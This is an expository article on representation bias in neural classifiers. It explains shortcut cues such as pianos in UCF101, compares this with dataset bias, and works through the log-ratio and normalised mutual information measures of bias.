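# Representation bias in neural classifiers: measuring it with normalised mutual information and reducing it by adversarial sample weighting

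## Background: classifiers, features and information about labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and a neural classifier learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. In action recognition, the input is a short video and the label names what the person in it is doing. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, collected 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, including "Playing Piano". Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, pointed out that no other class in UCF101 has a piano in it, and that the same is true of ActivityNet, another large video dataset. A program that can spot a piano in a single still frame will therefore pick out this class without any information about what the pianist's hands are doing.

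The piano here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task is about. Scenes can also be shortcuts. Li and colleagues note that "basketball dunk" and "soccer juggling" involve quite different movements, yet a classifier can separate them just by telling a basketball court from a soccer field.

### Why a high test score does not reveal a shortcut

A trained network does not necessarily depend on a shortcut just because one exists. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) tested this dependence directly in *Mimetics*. They trained a network on Kinetics, a collection of 400 action classes with about 240,000 training videos, and it classified 74.5% of the validation videos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8.6% on 713 clips of people miming 50 of those actions, mostly without the usual object. It misclassified all 17 clips of mimed piano playing. In one of them,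 somebody plays an imaginary piano on a cloth-covered table that looks rather like a massage table, and the network predicted "massage back".

Mimes exaggerate, though, and every method Weinzaepfel and Rogez tried on these clips scored below 15%, including methods that use only body pose. The fall from 74.5% to 8.6% therefore overstates the role of shortcuts. Another of their experiments is better evidence. They painted grey over the people in the Kinetics training videos, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on untouched videos. It scored 65.7%, less than nine points below the network trained on the full videos. The masking probably missed some people, since their detector found nobody in about 15% of Kinetics clips, often because only a head or a hand was in view. Even so, the training videos showed hardly any people, so the network must have relied mostly on objects and scenes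 to reach that score. Newer models still have this problem. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes action recognition models as relying too much on backgrounds and objects and too little on motion.

An ordinary test score shows none of this. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any cue that works in training works in testing too. Soomro and colleagues instead sorted the clips of each class into 25 groups, where the clips in a group might share a background or an actor, and recommended holding out a whole group at a time. This stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising a particular living room, but it can still use the piano, which appears in the held-out group as well.

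*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a small example of the problem, in which a simple three-layer network was trained on images of a star or a moon. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to go by position. At least three features are each enough to classify the original kind of image: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing a network on more of these images therefore cannot reveal which feature it uses.

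More data from the same source does not help either. Li and Vasconcelos (2019) argue in *REPAIR* that the problem comes from the procedure that collects the data, which usually supplies the test set as well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the validation data, which researchers use to choose between models and settings, often contain the same correlations. Researchers may therefore choose a model that exploits the shortcut.

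Networks often learn a shortcut even when the intended rule would fit the data equally well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. First, when several cues each allow perfect accuracy on the training set, the data do not determine which one the network should use, which the book calls underspecification. Second, networks learn simple cues more readily; for example, they tend to use colour rather than shape.

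### Features, the linear layer and the softmax

Most neural classifiers consist of a feature extractor, a linear layer and a softmax, in that order. The extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector of numbers z = φ(x), called the features. A typical image network produces a few hundred or a few thousand features. The function φ is called the feature representation.

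The linear layer computes one score for each class k, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

If one of the features happens to respond to black and white keys, training will probably give it a large positive weight in the score for "playing piano". The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for piano, violin and guitar become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

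Ordinary training adjusts the extractor and the linear layer together, making many small changes to all the weights, each in a direction that lowers a measure of error called the loss. Freezing the features means leaving φ unchanged and training only the w_k and b_k. What remains is logistic regression on a fixed list of numbers, which is a small problem and quick to solve. Full training shows what a network can learn from a dataset, whereas training only the last layer shows how well weighted sums of existing features can predict the labels. Li and Vasconcelos freeze the features so that they keep their original meaning. If an extractor of object features kept learning from action videos, it might end up extracting something else, and the results would no longer show that *objects* predict the labels.

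*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that a classifier can make errors even when its features contain the information needed to avoid them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, in which about 95% of the training images put waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. After ordinary training, the network reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. The features therefore carried the information about the bird, but the linear layer had put too much weight on the background. The network's feature extractor had already been trained on ImageNet, a very large set of photographs, which must have helped, although they report similar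 results on other datasets without this pretraining.

### Measuring information about a label

Information theory gives an exact way to measure how well the features predict the label. To introduce the quantities involved, let Y be the result of a fair coin toss, and let Z be the report of a friend who saw the coin land but names the wrong side one time in ten. Y represents the label, and Z, a noisy copy of Y, represents the features.

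**Entropy** measures the uncertainty about Y before one knows anything else:

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

**Conditional entropy**, H(Y|Z), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. If the friend reports heads, the coin shows heads with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the lopsided coin. A report of tails also leaves 0.469 bits, so H(Y|Z) is 0.469 bits.

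**Mutual information** is the difference between the two:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Here it comes to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Someone who believes the friend will be right 90% of the time, and yet the report supplies only a little over half of the information in the toss. The relation between accuracy and information is quite uneven:

| How often the copy is right | H(Y\|Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
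| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 |

**Cross-entropy**, the loss that most classifiers minimise, connects these quantities to training. It is the average, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If a classifier receives only the friend's report but ignores it, always giving heads and tails 0.5 each, its cross-entropy is 1 bit. A second classifier with the same input gives 0.9 to the side the friend names. Its loss is 0.152 bits nine times in ten and 3.322 bits one time in ten, which averages to 0.469 bits. A third, overconfident classifier gives 0.99 to the named side. It is right as often as the second, but its loss is so large when it is wrong that its cross-entropy is 0.677 bits.

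The 0.469 bits of the well-judged classifier equal H(Y|Z), and this is no accident. No classifier that sees only Z can have a lower expected cross-entropy than H(Y|Z), and it reaches that floor only when its probabilities are the true ones. A quantity that looks abstract thus becomes something one can estimate by training a classifier and reading off its loss, which is how Li and Vasconcelos arrive at their bias score. (Most software uses natural logarithms and so reports the loss in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats.)

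*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines shortcuts in the same terms for robot models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into actions. Its definition requires positive mutual information between the task and an irrelevant visual cue in the training data. Almost any accidental regularity meets this requirement, which establishes only that the cue is available. To test whether a model uses the cue, the paper pairs cues with the wrong tasks and counts how often the model attempts the task the cue suggests instead of the one in the instruction.

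### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples

Mutual information describes a whole dataset. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines two terms for single examples. An example is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the shortcut gives it the right label, and bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong. If the rule is "a piano means playing piano", nearly every piano clip in UCF101 is bias-aligned. A "playing piano" clip of someone miming at a table would be bias-conflicting, and so would a "cleaning" clip of someone dusting a piano.

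Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 4,555 show a bird on its matching background and 240 do not. A rule that predicts the label from the background alone is therefore right on 95% of them, and would do about as well on any test set with the same proportions. The label has an entropy of 0.78 bits, which is less than 1 because one kind of bird is much more common than the other. Knowing the background reduces this to 0.24 bits, so the mutual information between background and label is 0.54 bits. Nam and colleagues call a dataset biased when the conditional entropy of the label given some unintended attribute is close to zero, provided that a rule based on that attribute is possible. They do not say how close, so whether Waterbirds qualifies is a matter of judgement.

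Their experiments also show that a strong correlation is not always harmful. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, then tested on a set in which every digit appeared equally often in every colour. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one whose training data had no such correlation. When they instead trained a network to identify the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, it scored 99.97%. The colour was easier to learn than the digit, so the network did not rely on the digit as a shortcut.

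Only bias-conflicting examples can distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut, and in a dataset like Waterbirds they are one image in twenty. Anyone who builds or borrows such a dataset therefore needs a way to measure how much information a given kind of feature contains about the label. If the amount is too high, they may be able to reduce it by choosing which of the existing examples to keep, as Li and Vasconcelos's method REPAIR does. Whether a classifier trained on the remaining examples will be any better at the task is a further question.

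## What representation bias is and how it differs from dataset bias

A dataset has representation bias towards a feature representation to the degree that those features predict its labels. UCF101, for example, is biased towards object features because objects such as pianos help to predict the label. Dataset bias, an older idea, is a mismatch between a dataset and the world, or between two datasets, and it shows up when a model trained on one does worse on another. Li and colleagues introduced the term "representation bias" partly to distinguish the two, and they were right to do so, though not quite for the reason they gave.

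### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a linear classifier to identify which of twelve well-known collections an image came from, a test they called Name That Dataset. They used 1,000 training images from each collection. The best classifier was right on 39% of new images, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. Some of this accuracy is unsurprising, because one collection may consist of street scenes and another of single objects, so they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had a lot of side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

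Datasets can differ without causing harm, so Torralba and Efros checked whether the differences matter by training a car classifier on each of six datasets and testing each classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them.

| Test set | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Average of classifiers trained on the other five |
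|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Each row compares classifiers on the same test images, so differences in difficulty between the test sets cannot explain the loss. Comparing one classifier across several test sets can mislead. The "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other test sets, but only because Caltech-101 and MSRC are very easy.

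Torralba and Efros suggested four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias can arise when a keyword search returns only certain kinds of picture. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the middle. An image search for "mug", for example, returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Labelling also varies, because one person may write "grass" where another writes "lawn". The images *without* the object may also be a poor sample of everything else in the world. When they tested car detectors against a mixture of such images from all six datasets, scores fell by 16 to 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL.

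They could not measure the mismatch with the world directly, because that would require a fair sample of the world, which would be another dataset that might have its own biases.

### The same game with newer datasets

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with far larger and supposedly more varied collections. They trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a crawl of the web). The network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the same three datasets. Across all twenty combinations of three datasets from six, network accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%.

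*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) links some of the differences to how people built the datasets. YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes and social occasions, probably because that is what Flickr users upload. DataComp's creators kept images that resembled ImageNet photographs, which may be why its pictures tend to show a single object.

However, much of the accuracy may come from traces of image resizing, a less interesting cue. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the three collections differ in the original size of their images, and that resizing an image to a standard size leaves such traces. They gave three trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. In another test they shrank each real image, enlarged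 it again and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained on what was left reached 88 to 89% accuracy, slightly more than networks trained on the full images. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subtraction also leaves the fine edges of whatever the picture shows.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose grouping images by content without using the dataset names, then checking how well the groups match the datasets. The match was 46.95% for the same three collections, and they conclude that real differences in content are small. That seems too strong, because clustering groups images by whatever varies most among them and can easily miss a moderate difference in the mix of subjects. Ordinary classifiers have the opposite fault, because they use any difference. It is still unclear how much of the 84.7% depends on content.

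In *Name That Dataset*, the label is the name of the dataset an image comes from, and the intended cue is what the image shows. Image size is a shortcut because traces of resizing predict the label without that cue, so the game has a representation bias of its own. Similarly, for chest X-rays, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes high accuracy mainly to pixel intensity and texture, and hardly at all to anatomy.

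Classifiers can also learn to tell text datasets apart. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a linear classifier on frozen features from a language model to identify which of seven collections a conversation between a person and a chatbot came from. They hid the chatbot's replies and deleted markers that gave away the source, such as privacy tags. The classifier was right for 53.3% of conversations, compared with 14.3% for guessing. They then selected subsets of three of the collections so that each pair matched in topic, purpose, style of follow-up and length. This lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

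Suh and Chang also trained models to imitate the users in each collection. The easier it was to tell two collections apart, the more performance a model trained on one tended to lose when they evaluated it on the other. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence that the game detects more than harmless quirks.

### The coin example

Li and colleagues explain the difference between the two biases with coins. Most coins land heads with probability 0.5, but suppose a researcher can obtain only coins for which the probability is 0.3. She tosses them n times and takes the share of heads as her estimate. Its variance is

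p(1 − p)/n = 0.21/n

so the typical error around 0.3 is about 0.046 after 100 tosses and 0.0046 after 10,000. Her estimate becomes very precise, and as a statement about her own coins it is correct. She goes wrong only if she announces that coins in general land heads 30% of the time, and further tosses of the same coins will never reveal the mistake.

Li and colleagues treat dataset bias as the variance of the estimate, which is 0.21/n in the coin example. In their view, an algorithm that does well on dataset A and badly on dataset B has a high variance because it has learned from too little data. Larger datasets should therefore remove dataset bias. They mention a rule of thumb of 1,000 examples per class and write that ImageNet and other large collections had already reduced this bias drastically. Representation bias corresponds to the choice of coins, which more tosses do not change.

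They also describe detecting dataset bias by testing one representation on several datasets, and representation bias by comparing several representations on one dataset. On UCF101, for example, a network that sees only three still frames of a video reaches 85.1% accuracy. This reveals a strong bias towards static features without the need for a second dataset.

### Whether dataset bias is only a shortage of data

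Dataset bias is more than variance, because real datasets don't behave like random samples from one source. Liu and He tested such samples by drawing three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC. A network could memorise which image belonged to which set, at least for small sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, the level of guessing. With the real datasets, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 84.7% with a million, because a larger sample makes the difference between distributions easier to learn. The objection about image size doesn't affect this conclusion, since the datasets come from different distributions whether the network uses size or subject matter.

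Liu and He also checked whether models still lose performance when tested on a different dataset. They trained one network on each of the six datasets without labels, using a method that rewards a network for matching two altered versions of the same image. On every test set, the network trained on the same dataset had the lowest loss. They then trained another network on a mixture, taking a sixth of the images from each dataset so that the total stayed the same. Its average loss across the six test sets was 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best network trained on a single dataset. Since the number of images had not changed, the improvement came from mixing the sources, and a shortage of data alone cannot explain it.

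Torralba and Efros had expressed the same problem as an exchange rate between datasets. For a car detector tested on PASCAL, they estimated that one training example from LabelMe was worth 0.26 of an example from PASCAL. Performance grows slowly with data, so modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples might take ten times as many. If the extra examples came from LabelMe, it would take about 50,000. More data helped, but the detector trained on the other dataset nearly always performed worse than the one trained on the dataset used for testing.

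The coin example can accommodate all this, with the parts relabelled. Judged against ordinary coins, the researcher's expected squared error is

0.21/n + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.21/n + 0.04

After 100 tosses, the 0.21/n term is 0.0021 and the other term is 0.04. Li and colleagues equate dataset bias with the 0.21/n term. Small samples probably explain some of the losses in 2011, when each car classifier had only 500 pictures of cars to train on. But the selection and capture effects that Torralba and Efros describe belong to the 0.04 term, because they make the coins in the researcher's drawer differ from coins elsewhere.

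The coin-toss example illustrates dataset bias rather well but representation bias poorly, because it has no features or labels, only a string of heads and tails. A year later, Li and Vasconcelos no longer use the variance account and instead describe dataset bias as a mismatch between a dataset and reality, or between two datasets, caused by human and systematic factors in how people collect the data.

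### What remains of the distinction

The two biases are detected differently because representation bias is a relation between features and labels inside one dataset, whereas dataset bias always involves a comparison with something outside it. Either can occur alone. A piano detector will work on both UCF101 and ActivityNet, so testing across the two datasets will not expose their shared shortcut. Conversely, if a dataset's photos of cars and motorbikes are all taken in one car park, the background carries no information about the label. A classifier trained on them may still do badly on motorway scenes.

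One bias often leads to the other, so Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call the two unrelated. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats, which nearly always appear on water. Unless the dataset also has plenty of pictures of rivers and lakes without boats, a classifier may learn to recognise the water instead. Torralba and Efros list poorly chosen negative examples, here the pictures without boats, as one of four causes of dataset bias. In this case, the poor choice creates a representation bias towards backgrounds.

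Conversely, a shortcut within one dataset can cause a large gap in accuracy between two datasets. Li and Vasconcelos gave each handwritten digit its own colour, trained a small network on the coloured digits and tested it on the original grey ones. When the colours were most distinctive, accuracy on the grey digits fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing, but it stayed high on coloured test digits.

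Li and colleagues' account of adding more data also needs amending. More examples collected by the same procedure will not remove either bias. Examples from elsewhere may reduce both, but they reduce representation bias only if they weaken the link between the cue and the label. Adding clips of people dusting, tuning and moving pianos to UCF101 would weaken the link between the piano and its label, whereas adding ActivityNet would not. Li and colleagues allow for this when they suggest adding data chosen to lower the bias.

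### Cross-domain and cross-bias generalisation

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, similarly distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. They separate the signal S, the cues essential for recognising the label Y, from the bias B, a shortcut. For a frog, S includes its shape and skin pattern, and B might be the swamp around it.

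| Kind of generalisation | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Any mixture | The same mixture |
| Cross-domain | Frogs and birds, both in the wilderness | Frogs and birds, both indoors |
| Cross-bias | Frogs in swamps, birds in the sky | Frogs in the sky, birds in swamps |

In the cross-domain case, the surroundings change, so p(B) differs between training and test data. In the cross-bias case, p(B) stays the same, but the dependence between B and Y in the training data changes in the test data. For example, swamps and skies appear in the same proportions in the test images, but with different animals in them.

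Cross-domain tests therefore probe dataset bias, and cross-bias tests probe reliance on a shortcut. If half the animals are frogs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. In the cross-domain training set, the surroundings provide 0 bits of information about the label because every animal is in the wilderness. In the cross-bias training set, they provide the full 1 bit. They also provide 1 bit in the cross-bias test set, because they still determine the animal, but the pairing is reversed, so the rule "a swamp means a frog" is always wrong there despite always being right in training. Mutual information measures the strength of a link within one dataset but not its direction, so equal values do not mean that the same rule will work on both datasets.

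The two cases are rarely separate in real data, and Bahng and colleagues assume a constant p(B) to separate them. In Weinzaepfel and Rogez's clips of mimed actions, most of the usual objects are missing and the surroundings no longer match the action, so both kinds of change occur. Terminology also varies. Bahng and colleagues use "dataset bias" for the swamp example, and cite Torralba and Efros for the term.

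### The ground-truth representation and calibrated datasets

To decide which cues are shortcuts, one needs some idea of what the task requires. Li and colleagues call the representation needed to solve the problem the ground-truth representation, φ_g. Their example is telling a triple jump from a long jump in a sports broadcast. Both events share the same stadium and the same short movements, running and jumping. Only the order of the movements differs, so φ_g has to capture order in time.

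Let M(D, φ) be the best performance on dataset D, such as accuracy, of any algorithm that uses the representation φ. Li and colleagues define a dataset as well calibrated if two conditions hold:

φ_g = argmax_φ M(D, φ)

M(D, φ) < M(D, φ_g) for every φ ≠ φ_g

A dataset is well calibrated if the ground-truth representation, φ_g, scores higher on it than any other representation. Researchers do not know φ_g, so they try a number of representations and adopt the one with the highest score as the "state of the art". On a well-calibrated dataset, the highest-scoring representation will approach φ_g as researchers try more of them. If the dataset is badly calibrated, years of competition may instead produce good object detectors and the false conclusion that recognising actions is just a matter of recognising objects.

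One weakness of the conditions is that a representation φ cannot satisfy the strict inequality if it contains everything in φ_g. Suppose φ also contains the colour of the floor. An algorithm that uses φ can ignore the floor, so its best performance cannot be lower than the best performance with φ_g. The condition therefore makes sense only for representations that lack something the task requires.

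The other weakness is that a calibrated dataset can still be heavily biased. If motion features reach 90% on a dataset and static features reach 85%, both conditions may hold, although a classifier could do very well without motion. Li and colleagues informally describe well-calibrated datasets as having no significant bias towards other representations, which is a stronger requirement than their formulas express. To make up for this, they add the criterion that, among the datasets on which φ_g does best, one should choose the dataset with the smallest worst-case bias towards a list of unwanted representations. They measure bias by comparing performance with chance.

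Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to check whether a dataset is calibrated, because φ_g is unknown. Researchers can instead name the representations they want to rule out and measure the bias toward each one. Li and colleagues compare this to a study of exercise and heart attacks, which has to control for age, wealth and family history. Both approaches have the same weakness, which is that researchers can control only for the factors they have thought of. For example, MPII-Cooking, a dataset of kitchen activities, was filmed in one kitchen with a fixed camera, which removes the scene as a cue. But a classifier can still use objects to distinguish cutting from opening, and short movements to distinguish many of the remaining classes.

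### When a bias is legitimate

A dataset ought to be biased towards its ground-truth representation, so a high bias is not a fault in itself. Li and Vasconcelos give the example of scene recognition, which may depend heavily on detecting objects. A room is a kitchen largely because it contains things like a cooker and a sink. If object features did not help to predict the labels in a dataset of indoor scenes, one would suspect that the labels were wrong.

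Under a useful test from Bahng and colleagues, changing the bias B should not change the label Y. A frog in a desert is still a frog, so a classifier that relies on the swamp around a frog is using a shortcut. A room without its cooker, sink and cupboards is no longer clearly a kitchen, so these objects are part of the task.

The piano is a harder case. Playing the piano requires one, but a clip that shows a piano could also show somebody sweeping the floor. The fault in UCF101 is that it has no clips of people doing something else near a piano. A measure of representation bias cannot by itself distinguish this fault from the harmless dependence of kitchens on cookers, so somebody has to decide what the task is.

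### Two other uses of the term

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use "representation bias" in a different sense, to mean that a sample under-represents part of the population, so that a model works less well for those people. They describe three ways this can happen. Developers may choose the wrong population, for example by using data from Boston for a system meant for Indianapolis. They may sample the right population perfectly and still have few examples of a small group, such as pregnant people in a dataset of adults aged 18 to 40. Or they may sample unevenly, as when medical records cover only patients ill enough for further tests. Their main example is ImageNet. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and classifiers trained on it do worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India.

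The Boston case is very close to what Torralba and Efros call dataset bias. The case of pregnant people is different because the sample matches the population exactly. Here more data can help if they include more of the missing group. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher who improves a model that often misses heart attacks in women by adding records of women who had them. Her colleague tries the same with a model that rates job applicants, but it doesn't improve because the human ratings it learns from are unfair to women. Liu and He also separate social bias from dataset bias, noting that a collection of indoor furniture may be free of social stereotypes and still represent the world extremely badly.

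Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, apply the phrase to what a network has learned. In one experiment they discuss, a small network learned to compute two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. Training the network on the nonlinear property first narrowed this gap. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether "bias" is the right word, since the two properties require different computations. They answer that the gap leads to biased conclusions anyway, because many common analysis methods treat variance as a sign of importance.

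Li and Vasconcelos treat the features as fixed and define representation bias as how well those features predict a dataset's labels. Lampinen and colleagues look for bias in the features themselves. The network's final linear layer recovers the hard property perfectly from the 5% of the variance that the property explains, so a linear classifier trained on the same frozen features could too. If a dataset's labels followed the hard property, the dataset would have a very high representation bias towards these features, even though an analysis based on variance might miss the property.

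## Measuring the bias with normalised mutual information

Three papers published between 2018 and 2020 measure representation bias in different ways, so the same dataset can have three quite different scores.

### Accuracy compared with chance

Li and colleagues proposed the first measure. It compares M(D, φ), the best accuracy possible with the representation φ, with M_rnd, the accuracy of assigning examples to classes at random. This measure, called the log ratio here, is

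L(D, φ) = log( M(D, φ) / M_rnd )

A log ratio of 0 means that the features do no better than chance. To measure this ratio on video datasets, Li and colleagues used three image networks of the same design. One was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, another 365 kinds of scene, and the third 204 attributes of people. They froze each network, extracted 2,048 features from each video frame, and trained a linear classifier to predict the action from those features. The classifier scored each frame separately, and they averaged its scores over 25 frames per test clip, so frame order could not affect the result.

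| Dataset | Classes | L, objects | L, scenes | L, people | Accuracy from object features (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.31 | 23% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 76% |
| ActivityNet | 200 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 20% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 47% |
| Charades | 157 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 5% |
| Hollywood2 | 10 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 54% |
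| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 9% |
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures by reversing the formula: M = M_rnd × exp(L). The published chance levels are rounded, so the accuracies may be off by a point or two. The logarithm must be natural, because random sets of three UCF101 classes had an average object bias of 1.08, just below the maximum for three classes, ln 3 = 1.10.

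Kinetics has the highest log ratio, and Li and colleagues call it the most biased of the eight datasets. Yet object features identify the right action in only 23% of its clips, compared with 76% in UCF101. KTH has the lowest log ratio, although accuracy on it is 74%. Diving48, a dataset of competitive dives that Li and colleagues built to have little static bias, has almost the same log ratio as KTH, but accuracy on it is 9%.

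These odd rankings arise because the highest possible log ratio depends on the number of classes. With K classes, chance accuracy is 1/K and a perfect classifier scores ln K, which is 1.79 for KTH, 3.87 for Diving48 and 5.99 for Kinetics. The same effect appears within a single dataset. When Li and colleagues drew three Kinetics classes at random, the log ratio for objects averaged 1.00, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. Actions were far easier to predict from objects with three classes than with all 400, but the measured bias fell from 4.51 to 1.00.

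Li and colleagues noticed that the bias tends to rise with the number of classes, and inferred that representation bias will become a more important problem as datasets grow. The table is poor evidence for that, because much of the rise comes from the formula itself. Their case for Diving48 is sounder, because HMDB51 has nearly the same number of classes and a log ratio more than twice as high. Comparing several representations on one dataset is also safe, because chance accuracy is the same for all of them. On Kinetics, for example, the log ratios of 4.51 for objects and 3.96 for scenes correspond to accuracies of 23% and 13%.

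Unequal class sizes can also inflate the log ratio. If 90% of the examples in a two-class dataset belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class is right 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' published table sets chance at one divided by the number of classes, which is 1/2 here, so the log ratio would be ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 even if the features were pure noise. Their formal definition avoids this problem because it defines chance as the performance of the worst representation, which would also be 90% here.

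### From cross-entropy to the bias score

Li and Vasconcelos replaced accuracy with cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities that the classifier gives as well as on which class comes first. They keep the features Z = φ(X) frozen and train a linear layer and softmax on them. This classifier is the bias estimator, and θ stands for its weights and constants. Its lowest achievable loss is

R*(D, φ) = min over θ of E[ −log P(Y | Z; θ) ]

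Suppose that training succeeds completely, so that the bias estimator outputs the true probability of each label given the features. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(Y | Z) = P(Y) × P(Z, Y) / ( P(Z) P(Y) )

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over the dataset gives

R* = E[ −log P(Y) ] − E[ log( P(Z, Y) / ( P(Z) P(Y) ) ) ] = H(Y) − I(Z;Y)

The first average is the entropy of the labels. The second is the mutual information, written in a form equivalent to H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Rearranging gives I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − R*, and dividing by H(Y) gives the bias score:

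B(D, φ) = I(Z;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − R*/H(Y)

Both quantities on the right are easy to estimate. R* is the bias estimator's average loss, and H(Y) comes from the class frequencies. H(Y) is also the loss of a classifier that ignores the input and gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, so B is the fraction of that loss that the features remove. For their video datasets, Li and Vasconcelos trained the bias estimator five times, varying the strength of the penalty on large weights, and took the highest B.

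The two expressions for B agree only if a linear layer can produce the true probabilities. If it cannot, R* is larger than H(Y|Z), so 1 − R*/H(Y) is smaller than I(Z;Y)/H(Y).

When B = 0, the features and labels are independent, and the bias estimator can predict labels no better than the class frequencies do. It can always match them on its own training data by setting every weight to zero and each class's constant to the logarithm of its frequency, so B cannot be negative there. When B = 1, the features fully determine the label, though a class can still have many different feature vectors. For example, pianos may be black or white, upright or grand, as long as none of these instruments appears in a clip with another label.

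The dataset with 90% of its examples in one class now gets a sensible score of B = 0, because noise removes none of the 0.469 bits of entropy in its labels. For the bird photographs in Waterbirds, the background provides 0.54 of the label's 0.78 bits, so B is 0.69.

B also separates KTH from Diving48, although their log ratios (1.48 and 1.47) are almost equal. The accuracies are enough to show this. The best guess from object features is right for only 9% of Diving48 clips, so at least log₂(1/0.092) = 3.4 bits of uncertainty about the class must remain, assuming that no other classifier could do much better with the same features. Forty-eight classes have an entropy of at most 5.6 bits, so B is at most about 0.38. On KTH, the guess is wrong for 26 to 28% of clips. The remaining uncertainty is greatest if the other five actions are then equally likely, and even in that case it is only about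 1.5 bits. If the six classes are about equally common, their entropy is about 2.6 bits, so B is at least 0.42.

### Older versions of the same ratio

Statisticians used this ratio long before anyone applied it to dataset bias. Longhai Li (2026), in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*, describes McFadden's R² of 1974 as the proportional reduction in empirical entropy. McFadden's R² is one minus the loss of a fitted model divided by the loss of a model with no predictors. If the fitted model is a logistic regression of the labels on frozen features, it equals B. *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models*, a paper on predicting consumer choices, likewise defines a model's "usefulness" as the percentage of entropy it explains.

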